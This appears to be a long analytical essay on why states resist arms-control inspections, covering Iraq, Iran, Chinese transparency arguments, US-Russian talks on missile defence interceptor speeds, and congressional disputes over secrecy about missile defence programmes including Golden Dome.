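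Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein resisted inspections to protect himself. The United States was secretly helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but once inside they could also learn how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office presented the same problem because it was responsible both for hiding the weapons programmes and for keeping Saddam alive.

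The pattern of obstruction is the best evidence for this explanation. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security, and in captured recordings he and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. The palaces and the security office were also plausible places to hide weapons, so the pattern alone would not rule out that Iraq obstructed the visits to hide them. The recordings and the absence of weapons make that motive much less likely for the later years.

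American officials mostly drew the opposite conclusion. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes how American analysts came to assume that the regime always deceived inspectors because it had weapons to hide. Before the war, the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq* claimed that seven years of Iraqi tricks were all meant to protect weapons programmes. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also fear for his safety, but senior officials treated his refusals as evidence of guilt. A government could make the same mistake if it followed Drexler's advice to treat a refusal of mutual security as a possible sign of hostile intent.

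Iraq's earlier cheating made the mistake easier. It had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, until the defection of Saddam's son-in-law exposed it. *Cheater's Dilemma*, an article in *International Security*, focuses on the problem facing a government that had lied and had to decide how much to admit. Every late confession also showed that earlier declarations had been false, so Iraq might have struggled to convince anyone even if it had opened the palaces.

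Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened. This is probably too strong, because Washington wanted to remove Saddam as well as his weapons and might have found another reason to attack. Iraq also intended to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so the inspectors would have had to stay indefinitely. The case shows convincingly that fear of disclosure can make an innocent government look guilty, but it cannot show that better-designed inspections would have prevented the invasion.

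### How much of the record does the theory explain?

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they examine account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The figure covers the conflict between Iraq and the United States, the competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. They base it on inflation-adjusted spending from a dataset of national military capabilities.

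It measures how much states spent in these races, not how much they spent because they feared inspections. The body of the article concludes more cautiously that the trade-off could be responsible for "a substantial portion" of failures to control arms. Even this conclusion depends on how well three settings represent other cases. The settings were chosen to vary in period, weapons and states, which makes a coincidence less likely, but large, well-documented rivalries may differ from the many cases in which no one ever proposed a treaty.

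Officials' statements are also limited as evidence, because they show that governments worried about what inspectors might learn, but not that a treaty would have followed without this worry. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, as the appendix reports, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and wanted the moral advantage. In such a case, we can learn little from the refusal about why there was no agreement, since the United States had not made a real offer.

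#### Gallagher and domestic politics

Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999) is a leading example of an older line of research that puts more weight on politics within each country. On this view, when factions argue about how much verification is enough, they are also arguing about the rival and about arms control itself. However much inspection is proposed, a treaty's opponents can ask for more and its supporters can say that less would be enough.

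Coe and Vaynman reply that these quarrels matter only because inspection is dangerous. If it posed no security risk, both governments could accept the level their most suspicious faction demanded. This is a good answer to the claim that factions merely disagree about how much cheating to expect. It is less convincing when factions oppose any agreement and use verification as an excuse, because they can raise their demands whenever the other side meets them.

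Their own evidence suggests the two explanations overlap. In 1984, American agencies disagreed about how much openness to inspectors was safe under a treaty banning chemical weapons. According to the appendix, the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted unimpeded access to every military and government-owned facility. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected that the Soviet Union could then demand to see sensitive sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. Soviet political leaders concluded during the 1980s that their armed forces had resisted inspectors more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. That conclusion helped make possible the inspections in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

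In the invented example, the safe level of 0.5 was a fact about the host. A real government has to estimate it, and the people who know most about a defence often have the most to lose if outsiders see that it works badly. A military service may honestly believe disclosure would be dangerous, or it may be protecting its reputation and budget. The political leaders who have to decide may find it hard to tell which.

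#### Dual-use technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) tests a related theory on a much larger set of cases. It identifies 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era and assesses how easily an observer can distinguish each one's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need more access to detect a violation if the military and civilian uses look alike. When a technology is widely used, an inspector who examines one use may learn about many others.

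| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: treaties face few information problems | Warships, aircraft and air defences: treaties rely on intelligence or restrict inspectors |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear technology: treaties allow intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and modern space technology: almost no treaties |

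This supports the general idea that the need to detect cheating and the fear of disclosure jointly limit what states can agree on. Because the authors cover every technology that meets their definition, they are harder to accuse of picking convenient examples. However, they coded the cases themselves, and some categories contain very few. Only two of their 29 cases fall in the most favourable category, and both involve rockets or space technology.

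Vaynman and Volpe's account also competes with part of Coe and Vaynman's. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union rejected the extensive inspections that the United States asked for. In 1972 they signed the SALT I agreement, which limited missile launchers without any inspectors. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise, because the Soviet Union had moved them into underground silos while space rockets still took off from large, well-known launch sites. Both changes reduced the need for inspectors, and their effects are difficult to separate.

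The results for air defences are fairly encouraging. Vaynman and Volpe find that states have agreed to limits on strategic air defences that they could verify with their own intelligence. For tactical systems, which protect forces in the field, treaties confined inspectors to particular places, such as the zones agreed by Israel and Egypt. But distinguishing defensive from offensive equipment is a different problem from distinguishing military from civilian equipment, so a state might need more intrusive inspections to verify the purpose of an anti-aircraft battery than to count it.

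Inspections look much less promising for computer network defences. These defences belong with cyber weapons in the bottom-right cell if armies, companies and households rely on the same software and expertise. An inspector who examined one system closely could then learn about many others.

### Does openness favour the stronger side?

Chinese officials and strategists have long argued that military transparency favours the strong. A powerful state can show most of its forces and remain safe, but a weaker one may depend on its rival's uncertainty. For decades China had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and it relied partly on concealment so that some would survive an attack. Its officials have preferred to be open about intentions, for example by promising not to use nuclear weapons first.

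The argument is sound for some kinds of information, such as missile locations. Suppose a weaker state hides 20 missiles among 100 shelters, and a stronger rival fires 40 perfectly accurate warheads, each at a different shelter. If the rival does not know which shelters hold missiles, it will destroy 8 missiles on average and leave 12 to retaliate. If it does know, it can destroy all 20 with 20 warheads. Now suppose the rival has 1,000 missiles and discloses all their locations. A perfect strike by the weaker state's 20 missiles, each carrying one warhead, would still leave 980. Publishing locations would therefore eliminate the weaker state's deterrent but have almost no effect on the stronger state's.

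In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a small amount of openness by a weak state can greatly improve a strong observer's prospects in a war against it, so the weak state can safely allow only a little. An agreement that gives both sides the same access can therefore be unequal in practice. This seems to explain some refusals better than a general taste for secrecy does.

Strong states refuse inspections too. Britain had one of the world's largest navies when it worried about its empty storerooms, and the United States worried about what Japan would see in the Philippines. Relative strength is only a rough guide to who loses from disclosure, because a powerful country can have a serious gap and a weaker one can have defences it would be happy to show.

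The weaker side may also learn more from mutual inspection, because inspectors from a less advanced country may bring home ideas that save years of work. In a 1951 estimate quoted in the appendix, the CIA expected the United States to gain more background information than the Soviet Union, because Soviet society was so closed. But it thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, where Soviet intelligence was poor.

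Another reply is that secrecy can also hurt the weaker state. If its rival assumes the worst and builds more weapons, the weaker state will struggle to keep up. It could agree to show the range of its air defences or accept a limit on their number while keeping the locations of its deterrent missiles secret. The Chinese argument justifies withholding facts that would help a stronger state to attack, but it needs further support to justify withholding everything else.

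China's future behaviour might show how much its position rests on weakness. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States. If it catches up and then accepts more openness, China will look sincere in having made the argument. If it still refuses, other explanations, such as the habits of a closed political system, will look more likely.

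### Iran and the neutral inspector

Coe and Vaynman suggest that the trade-off should be milder when states can observe each other well from outside, when both have open societies, or when a third party does the inspecting. With better satellites, a state can learn what it needs to know without inspectors. In an open society, journalists and companies already publish much of what an inspector would learn. A third party could see everything and report only whether the host was complying.

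Better sensors can also make inspections harder to accept. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* stresses what it calls demonstrable control, the ability to prove to the host what a monitoring tool can and cannot collect. This is easy with a fixed camera of agreed resolution but hard with a drone, which can change course and whose owner may not want to explain how it works. Even a human inspector is a problem, since the host can confiscate his notes but cannot check what he remembers.

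Third-party inspectors solve the problem only if both sides trust them. The rival has to believe that they will report violations, and the inspected state has to believe that they will pass on nothing else. In Iraq, the CIA destroyed the inspected state's trust by infiltrating the UN inspections.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tried to limit what inspectors could reveal by limiting where they went. Coe and Vaynman note that it let inspectors closely monitor reactors and enrichment plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly carried out explosives tests relevant to nuclear weapons. Access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack. Coe and Vaynman argue that critics who wanted perfect verification were asking for a deal Iran could not safely accept.

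In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping the attackers, including by passing confidential information to Israel, and Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, denied that its work had enabled the attacks.

The public record does not settle whether inspection data helped Israel and the United States attack Iran's nuclear sites. They did not need inspectors to find the main ones. Western governments had publicly revealed the underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, before the IAEA first visited it. Inspectors could have known more sensitive details, such as building layouts, where Iran stored its enriched uranium and who worked at the sites. Those details would be useful to an attacker, but Israel and the United States also had their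 own spies and satellites.

A host will show inspectors less if it believes, with or without proof, that they helped an enemy or might do so. This makes its rivals more suspicious, even if the inspectors kept every secret. After the attacks on Iran, the IAEA could not verify for months where the country's most highly enriched uranium was.

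## What happened when the United States offered Russia a look at its missile defences?

Unlike Britain, Iraq and Iran, which all tried to limit what foreigners saw, the United States offered Russia access during their long argument about missile defence in Europe. Between 2002 and 2013 it proposed exchanging information, hosting Russian officers at its bases and letting Russia measure an interceptor in flight. Russia accepted a few small offers but mostly wanted something else.

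American officials said the system would protect Europe from Iranian missiles. Russian officials said it might also stop their intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the long-range nuclear missiles that Russia counts on to deter an attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had limited such defences since 1972, but President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it in 2002. After that, Russia could be reassured only by evidence of a gap in the American defence that its missiles could still get through.

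### Why the argument was about speed

An interceptor burns its fuel early in its flight and coasts the rest of the way. Its speed when the motor stops, known as its burnout velocity, largely determines what it can reach. If we ignore acceleration and gravity, an interceptor covers about 600 km in 200 seconds at 3 km/s and about 900 km at 4.5 km/s, so only the faster one could reach a missile that passes 800 km away.

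The National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021), a joint study by American and Russian scientists, makes a more careful calculation for Russian missiles in fixed silos. The calculation covers only whether an interceptor could reach the missile in time, not whether it would hit. An interceptor launched from the planned base at Redzikowo in Poland would need a speed of more than 5.5 km/s to reach an ICBM flying from Vypolzovo, in western Russia, to Washington.

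The United States has never officially released the speed of the Standard Missile-3 (SM-3), the interceptor it eventually chose for Europe. The table uses the study's estimates and published figures for two plans the United States cancelled.

| Interceptor | Speed | Distance in 200 seconds | Could it reach a Russian ICBM from Poland? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM-3 IB | about 3.5 km/s | 700 km | No |
| SM-3 IIA | about 4.5 km/s | 900 km | No |
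| SM-3 IIB (cancelled 2013) | 5.5 km/s | 1,100 km | From a few Russian sites, if launched almost at once |
| Bush's ground-based interceptor (cancelled 2009) | 5.5–6.0 km/s | 1,100–1,200 km | In theory |

In *Missile Defense Against Iran Without Threatening Russia* (2013), Sankaran modelled the reach of the SM-3 IIB interceptor. If launched at the same instant as its target, it could intercept ICBMs from five sites in western Russia, but missiles from at least nine others would escape. If launched more than 45 seconds later, it could not catch any of them. Some Russian experts thought a radar in Norway could start tracking an ICBM 140 seconds after launch, and Sankaran allows another 15 seconds to calculate an intercept and fire. For an interceptor travelling at 4.5 km/s, that 155-second delay reduces its reach by about 700 km.

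Other American analysts took Russia's worry more seriously. *The Technical Basis for Russian Concern over NATO Missile Defense* (2011), a Federation of American Scientists fact sheet, accompanied a study which found that the faster SM-3s could in theory intercept Russian missiles. The plan at the time called for about 440 interceptors, most of them on ships. Sankaran agrees that SM-3 IIAs on ships in the North Sea and the Barents Sea could reach some ICBMs if the interceptors were launched immediately, but not after a delay of 155 seconds.

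Any state that obtained the interceptors' speed could also use it to look for undefended routes into Europe. Suppose an interceptor has 200 seconds to meet an Iranian missile at a point 800 km away. It would get there in time at 4.5 km/s but not at 3.5 km/s, so an Iranian planner who doesn't know the speed can't tell whether that route is undefended.

A less precise figure would be enough for Russia. If its ICBMs come no closer than 1,100 km in the same 200 seconds, interceptors slower than 5.5 km/s cannot reach them. Proof that the interceptors fly slower than 5 km/s would reassure Russia and leave Iran uncertain, provided that the interceptors stay where they are.

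An interceptor's speed reveals less about gaps than American critics of disclosure implied, because coverage also depends on how the radars work together. Using the same assumed speeds, the National Academy of Sciences study finds noticeable gaps over Europe if an interceptor can launch on data from a distant radar but needs the radar at its own base to guide it to its target. If any radar in the network can guide it, SM-3 IIAs could defend nearly all of Europe against missiles from Tabriz in north-western Iran. The study also traces a missile flying from Mashhad to London in about 17 minutes. The radar in Turkey can track it for about two minutes and the one in Poland for another two, but it never comes within range of the one in Romania. Iran would probably learn more from how these radars share data than from a more exact figure for interceptor speed.

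### The first offers

On 24 May 2002, shortly before the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Bush and President Vladimir Putin signed a joint declaration. According to the text published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, they agreed to exchange information on missile defence programmes and tests, visit each other's tests and observe each other's systems. The passage on these measures sets no minimum for what either side had to show.

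By 2007 the Bush administration was planning to put ten interceptors in Poland and a tracking radar in the Czech Republic. These were the fast interceptors in the last row of the table, so Russia had a stronger technical case against the plan than it would have later. Putin offered to share data from a radar Russia leased in Azerbaijan if the United States dropped the plan.

In October Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Secretary of Defense Robert Gates brought their own ideas to Moscow. According to Boese's *U.S., Russia Swap Arms Ideas*, these included stationing personnel at each other's sites and perhaps not activating the system until there was "definitive proof" of a threat. A chronology in the National Academy of Sciences study also lists Russian liaison officers at American sites, technical monitoring of activity at the Polish and Czech sites, and a promise to discuss any major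 changes to those sites with Russia first.

The Americans put the offers in writing in November, and Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov complained that they had shrunk. The Arms Control Association's *Europe Anti-Missile Plan Faces Hard Sell* reports that he said Washington had withdrawn its offer to leave the silos empty and the radar off until a threat appeared. He also said it no longer accepted a permanent Russian presence or a Russian say in activating the system. An American official replied that the Russians had read too much into what Rice and Gates said. Any Russian presence would depend on the consent of Poland and the Czech Republic, which Moscow had dominated until 1989.

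In a declaration at Sochi in April 2008, Russia still opposed the two sites but said the measures the United States had offered would be "important and useful in assuaging Russian concerns" if both countries agreed on them and carried them out. That August, Russia went to war with Georgia, and NATO and Russia suspended their work on defences against shorter-range missiles.

Lavrov was still asking for information in October 2008, when he said Russia needed to know where the radar was pointing and what was happening at the Polish base. A month later, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said in an interview in WPS's *Latest developments in missile defense talks with the United States* that even a permanent Russian presence at both sites would not be a solution. He wanted a joint assessment of the Iranian threat, a system that included Russian radars, and an agreed way of making decisions.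 But Barack Obama had just won the presidential election and Moscow hoped to get better terms from him, so it may have refused partly because it was waiting for him to take office.

### An invitation to measure an interceptor

In 2009 Obama replaced Bush's plan with one that used SM-3 interceptors on ships and at bases in Romania and Poland. The new plan started with slower versions and ended with the 5.5 km/s SM-3 IIB around 2022. In November 2010 Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, proposed a joint system in which Russia and NATO would each defend one sector of Europe.

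*Russia's sectoral defense* (2012), a post on the analyst Pavel Podvig's blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, explains that Russia wanted to keep its ICBMs out of reach of NATO's interceptors. According to a slide from the Russian General Staff, that would have left NATO unable to protect the Baltic states, parts of Poland or most of Norway, and Russia would have defended them instead. NATO answered that it alone was responsible for defending its members.

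In October 2011 the Pentagon invited Russia to watch one or more tests of the SM-3 interceptor with its own radars and other sensors. It would not hand over classified performance data, a spokesman says in The Moscow Times' *Russia Invited to Size Up U.S. Missiles*, but the Russians could measure the interceptor's speed, altitude and distance. Ellen Tauscher, the State Department official leading the talks, said an SM-3 could only "chase the tail" of a Russian missile and that the Russians might believe this only if they saw it for themselves.

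RTTNews' *US Rejects Russia's Demand For Legal Guarantee On Missile Defense Capability* reports that she gave more details in March 2012. The Russians would take their readings from international waters, and the Americans would tell them when the target missile was due to launch, as they routinely told sailors and pilots. With its own readings, Russia would not have had to trust a figure from the Pentagon.

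Lavrov had already said that Russia was being asked to watch the progress of a plan that threatened it. In the spring of 2012, Ryabkov turned down the invitation to observe a U.S. missile test. He told Interfax that seeing one event would not ease Russia's concerns and that Russia wanted to evaluate the system independently, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Won't Accept Invitation to Observe U.S. Missile Test*.

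He had a point, because the interceptor that worried Russia most, the SM-3 IIB, existed only as a design, so no radar could measure it. But a state short of data would normally take what it could get, and Russia had done so before. *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments* (Aftergood, 2017) quotes the head of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency telling Congress that the agency had sought permission three times between 2007 and 2011 to show Russia classified information about flight tests. Russians attended tests in 2007 and 2010, although the Americans could disclose the information only orally and visually. The Americans did not invite them to the third test.

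At a conference in Moscow in May 2012, the Russian defence minister described the talks as practically at a dead end. The Moscow Times' *Defense Minister* (2012) reports that General Staff head Nikolai Makarov said there that Russia had only one condition, which was that the zone in which present or future interceptors could work must not cross its border. He denied that this would restrict the system's specifications, but a faster interceptor would have had to be based farther from Russia, so he was asking the United States to guarantee a permanent gap in its coverage.

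### The fight in Congress

While Russia was turning down the chance to measure the SM-3 interceptor's speed, Republicans in Congress were trying to stop the administration from disclosing it. The Washington Times (2011) reported that Tauscher had discussed giving Russia the SM-3's burnout velocity. A State Department spokesman denied any such offer. The Moscow Times' *Secret Data Offered for Missile Shield Approval* reports that a few months later a Pentagon spokeswoman said no decision had been made but did not rule out sharing the figure. She did rule out sharing telemetry, the data that an interceptor transmits in flight, and the technology that lets it destroy a missile by colliding with it.

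Riki Ellison, who led a missile defence advocacy group, warned that Russia could use the speed and other technical data to develop countermeasures and could pass the data on. Paula DeSutter, who had been responsible for arms control verification under Bush, made a fuller case in *Open Secrets*, a 2013 article on the conservative news site the Washington Free Beacon. She expected Russia to give the data to countries such as Iran, which could then design missiles to beat the defences. She also thought the United States would get nothing in return, because technical data had never persuaded Russia to accept the system.

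The danger that Russia would leak the figure was real but probably small. Sankaran argues that Russia could already estimate the interceptors' characteristics with its own early-warning satellites, and it could have passed those estimates to Iran. An official figure would have removed some uncertainty, but so would a Russian measurement, which the administration had openly invited.

Apart from their concerns about secrecy, Republicans feared that a conversation about interceptor speeds would turn into a negotiation about speed limits, as it had in talks with Russia during the 1990s. This fear was reasonable, because Russia was asking for such limits. When the Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty in 2010, it stated that it would accept no restrictions on missile defence, and the administration repeated that position in its talks with Moscow.

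### The last proposal

In March 2013 the United States cancelled the SM-3 IIB interceptor. A month later Obama sent Putin a letter, which the Russian newspaper Kommersant obtained. According to Interfax's *Obama proposes exchanging info on missile defense in letter to Putin* (2013), he proposed a legally binding transparency agreement, under which the two countries would exchange information to confirm that neither's programmes threatened the other's deterrent.

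This went further than the political statement the United States had been offering, but it only required the two sides to share information and did not limit what they could build. The Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S. Trade Missile Defense Offers* cites reports that Obama meant to conclude it as an executive agreement, which would not need the Senate's approval. The Pentagon declined to comment, so the terms are known only from press accounts.

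Russia's first reactions were mixed. One Russian diplomat told Kommersant that Moscow could well accept. According to The Moscow Times' *Diplomat Calls U.S. Missile Defense Offer Insufficient* (2013), Ryabkov called the proposals "concrete" and "serious" but insufficient, and asked for more specific technical guarantees. In his reply, Putin reportedly still sought a legal guarantee that the interceptors would not threaten Russian ICBMs. In June he agreed with Obama that both countries should be more open. The Arms Control Association reported that by August Washington was still waiting for a formal counterproposal, and that the Russian defence minister had said interceptors at sea, especially in the Barents and Baltic Seas, should also be on the agenda.

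In October 2013 Putin dissolved his government's working group on missile defence cooperation with NATO. American and Russian officials held their last meeting on the subject in New York that December. In March 2014 the Pentagon suspended all contact with the Russian military over Russia's seizure of Crimea. Putin said missile defence had partly prompted his decision to take Crimea.

### Would more data have persuaded Russia?

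American secrecy may have left too little information in the offers. If so, Russia would likely have responded better to fuller offers, used its chances to collect data and complained mainly about what the Americans were hiding. Or Russia may have wanted legal limits, which no data could replace. In that case, it would likely have passed up useful data, asked for restrictions on speed, numbers and location, and kept asking after the most threatening interceptor was gone.

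The talks of 2007 and 2008 give some support to the first explanation. Lavrov objected that the written offers were weaker than the spoken ones, and Russia said at Sochi that the measures would help. A firmer offer of permanent monitoring might have moved the talks forward before the war in Georgia. But Lavrov also wanted a say in switching the system on, which would have given Russia some control over the system rather than more information about it.

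The second explanation fits much better from 2011 onwards. Russia refused to measure an interceptor and asked for guarantees based on "military-technical" criteria. Sankaran found only one public account of what these would involve. Some measures would have provided information, such as stationing Russian observers at American and NATO sites. Others were restrictions, including changes to the software of American radars and a ban on bringing ships with interceptors close to the paths of Russian missiles. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia also demanded limits on the interceptors' speed, number and location.

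The strongest evidence is the cancellation of the SM-3 IIB, which did more than any disclosure could have done because it removed the interceptor Russia had complained about most. If Russia had mainly lacked proof that its ICBMs were out of reach, its demands should have softened. Instead, it kept asking for a legal guarantee and turned its attention to ships.

Some Russians had also stopped disputing the limits of the American defences. A 2012 report by a Moscow institute found that the United States could not stop a Russian retaliatory strike and would not be able to in the foreseeable future. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin said that Russia had worked out how to penetrate the shield and that it posed no military threat, according to The Moscow Times' *How to Break the Deadlock on Missile Defense*. He may have been boasting for a domestic audience. But if the Russian government already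 believed the shield had gaps, more evidence of them would do little to reassure it.

Russia could still have sincerely wanted limits. Data describe the interceptors a state has today, and Tauscher had said that the American system must keep pace with the threat. Its ships could also change location within weeks. Mostly Missile Defense's *Strategic Capabilities of SM-3 Block IIA Interceptors* (2016) points out that the four American destroyers based in Europe for this mission were only 12% of the 33 ships then equipped for missile defence, and that the navy could quickly send the others elsewhere. Even with proof that an SM-3 IIA in Poland could not reach a Russian ICBM, Russia would not have known where the ships would be in a crisis.

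The United States was willing to show Russia the gap in its missile defences but would not promise to leave it open. This differs from the usual case, in which a host refuses access because it fears what the observer would learn.

Podvig is more critical of Moscow, calling the dispute "pure politics" in the comments under his post and saying almost everyone in Russia gained from exaggerating the threat. He thought the ministry's modelling was poor because it assumed that interceptors would launch almost immediately and gave them generous speeds. *Russia threatening to respond to US missile shield Europe* (2011), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, argues that Russia wanted either to help run the system or to impose technical limits on it, and was also trying to get the United States out of Poland and Romania altogether.

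We can't easily tell how far he is right, because the United States never offered legal limits. Russia would probably have signed them if it feared future interceptors. If it wanted a grievance or a veto, it would have found a new objection. We can say with some confidence that releasing the burnout velocity in 2012 would not have ended the dispute.

### The position in 2026

Congress has since made that release much harder. It wrote a ban covering Russia into permanent law in 2015 and extended it to China in December 2024. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions relating to missile defense information and systems*, still in force in April 2026, bars the Pentagon from spending money to give either country the burnout velocity of American interceptors or any classified missile defence information. A related provision from 2021 requires the defence secretary to notify Congress 45 days before letting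 Russian or Chinese visitors tour certain missile defence sites, and to certify that they will get no technical data.

Russia meanwhile relied on its own weapons. In 2018 Putin announced missiles that do not follow a ballistic path and said they made missile defences useless. The American system has also improved. After an SM-3 destroyed an ICBM-like target near Hawaii, an article by Defend Democracy Press claimed that Russia had been right all along. The test shows why Russia doubted that a measurement made in 2012 would stay reassuring, but it does not prove the article's claim, because hitting such a target is different from launching an interceptor from Poland in time to catch a Russian missile.

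The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, has proposed combining the two things the governments argued about, transparency and limits. Its suggestions include watching each other's interceptor tests and banning interceptors in space. American law would still let the Pentagon share early-warning data with Russia or China. It is less clear whether it would let the Pentagon repeat the 2011 invitation, in which the Russians would have measured an interceptor's speed themselves.

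## What does secrecy about missile defences protect, and what does it cost?

Governments withhold facts about their missile defences, including how many interceptors they have and how fast these fly, what their radars can see, how tests go and where enemy missiles land. An attacker could use any of these facts, but the legislators, taxpayers and soldiers who depend on a defence need some of them to find out whether it works.

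### What an attacker could do with each fact

An attacker who knows the size of an interceptor stock can work out how many missiles would exhaust it, as with the 720 anti-aircraft missiles in the earlier example. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American Patriot system defended Israel and Saudi Arabia against Iraqi Scud missiles. In *Operation Desert Storm*, Davis (1992) told Congress on behalf of its audit office, the GAO, that crews usually fired two interceptors at each target. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US Army had only three of the improved interceptors that could destroy a missile's warhead. By the end of January 1991, it had about 600 in the Gulf. Iraq might have acted differently in August if it had known the Army had only three.

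A map of the radars helps an attacker choose a route. Over flat ground, a radar can see a target up to roughly 4.12 × (√*r* + √*t*) km away, where *r* and *t* are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. A radar 16 m up can see an aircraft at 10,000 m from about 430 km away, but a cruise missile at 49 m only from about 45 km. At 250 metres a second, that missile reaches the radar about three minutes after coming into view. With the map, an attacker can look for a path that keeps low-flying missiles out of sight for longer.

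Details of tests can reveal what confuses the sensors. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so a defence has to tell them apart. An attacker who knew which decoys the testers had used could build different ones. Iraq produced decoys by accident in 1991, when its modified Scud missiles tended to break up as they fell, leaving a trail of debris behind the warhead. Iraq had lengthened the Scud's fuel tanks and lightened its warhead to double its range, as Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) explain in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*.

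At least 45% of the 158 Patriots fired in the Gulf War went after debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*. These shots also reduced the stock of interceptors. Crews fired an average of 3.6 interceptors per engagement over about 44 engagements. At that rate, 600 interceptors would have lasted for about 170 engagements, compared with 300 at two per target.

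Reports of where missiles landed can help an attacker correct his aim. Suppose his missiles land on average 600 m beyond their target, with a standard deviation of 300 m. He learns little from one impact, because he cannot separate the constant error from chance. The average of four impacts has a standard error of 300 ÷ √4 = 150 m, which is accurate enough for him to correct most of the 600 m error. He can also learn from these reports which missiles got past the interceptors, and so where the defence is weak.

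### The Pentagon's test schedule

Until February 2018, when it stopped doing so, the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency listed the timing and objectives of its coming flight tests in each year's budget request. Its director, Lieutenant General Samuel Greaves, cited a "need to safeguard critical defense information". Aftergood (2018) noted in *DOD Classifies Missile Defense Flight Test Plans* that the agency had not publicly justified the change in any more detail. Congress would still get the schedule. The Associated Press (2018) reported that pilots and boat captains would also get about a week's warning of each launch, and that the agency would release results afterwards.

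A rival with months of notice can plan to put a ship with sensors near the test range. A week's notice makes this harder but still possible, especially for a country that keeps ships in the region. The test objectives are more sensitive than the dates because they show which kinds of missile the agency is preparing to stop.

Secrecy about dates also makes it harder for outsiders to see delays. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester from 1994 to 2001, called the agency's argument "ridiculous" and said its schedule was notorious for slipping, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *DOD now treating missile defense flight test plans — once public — as classified* (2018). The GAO found that the agency completed only four of its eight planned flight tests that fiscal year.

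Other information disappeared besides the schedule. Mostly Missile Defense's *Tables of Intercept Tests* (2018) records that the Pentagon's operational testers had stopped publishing an unclassified version of their yearly assessment of the whole system, and that the agency had removed the link to its list of past hits and misses. The blog published a list rebuilt from public information, and within days the agency put an updated version of its own back. The two lists differed on one test, which the agency counted as a hit but the Pentagon's own testers had scored as "no kill" because the interceptor struck only a glancing blow.

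Congress overruled the Pentagon's decision to classify the test schedule that summer. Section 1681 of the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) requires the agency to publish the fiscal year and quarter of each planned test. Congress rarely overrides a classification decision, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the executive branch sees such laws as infringing on its authority.

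This was a sensible compromise because a quarter is precise enough to show that a test is late but too vague for a rival to know when to send a ship. The law does not require the agency to publish objectives, although outsiders can work some of them out. Mostly Missile Defense's *Upcoming MDA Flight and Intercept Tests* (2019) combined the new schedule with other open sources to list likely interceptors and targets for tests up to 2024. It listed one interception "with countermeasures" but did not identify them.

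### What Congress cannot find out about Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the planned missile shield over the whole United States that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. The Pentagon has not published the number and types of interceptors it will use, or how many incoming missiles the shield is meant to stop.

Republican-led defence committees in both chambers of Congress complained repeatedly in 2025 that they did not know enough about Golden Dome. According to Roll Call's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome's attributes* (2025), the House Appropriations Committee said its members did not know "what exactly it entails" and so could not judge whether it was feasible and affordable. A law enacted that December requires the president to answer a dozen questions about the system in an annual report.

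Congress had already provided $23 billion for Golden Dome when its appropriators said in January 2026 that they had been "unable to effectively assess resources" for particular parts of the programme (Defense One, 2026). They still lacked the cost, the schedule, measures of performance and a final design, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget*.

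The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, based its estimate for the shield on Trump's order because the administration had released no details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026). Its figure of up to $1.2 trillion over 20 years was more than six times the official $185 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, replied that the CBO had not estimated what he was building, an objection any agency can make when it withholds a design. He also complained that the CBO had not come to ask, according to Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026). But the CBO says the Pentagon rebuffed its repeated requests for a briefing, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026) reported in August.

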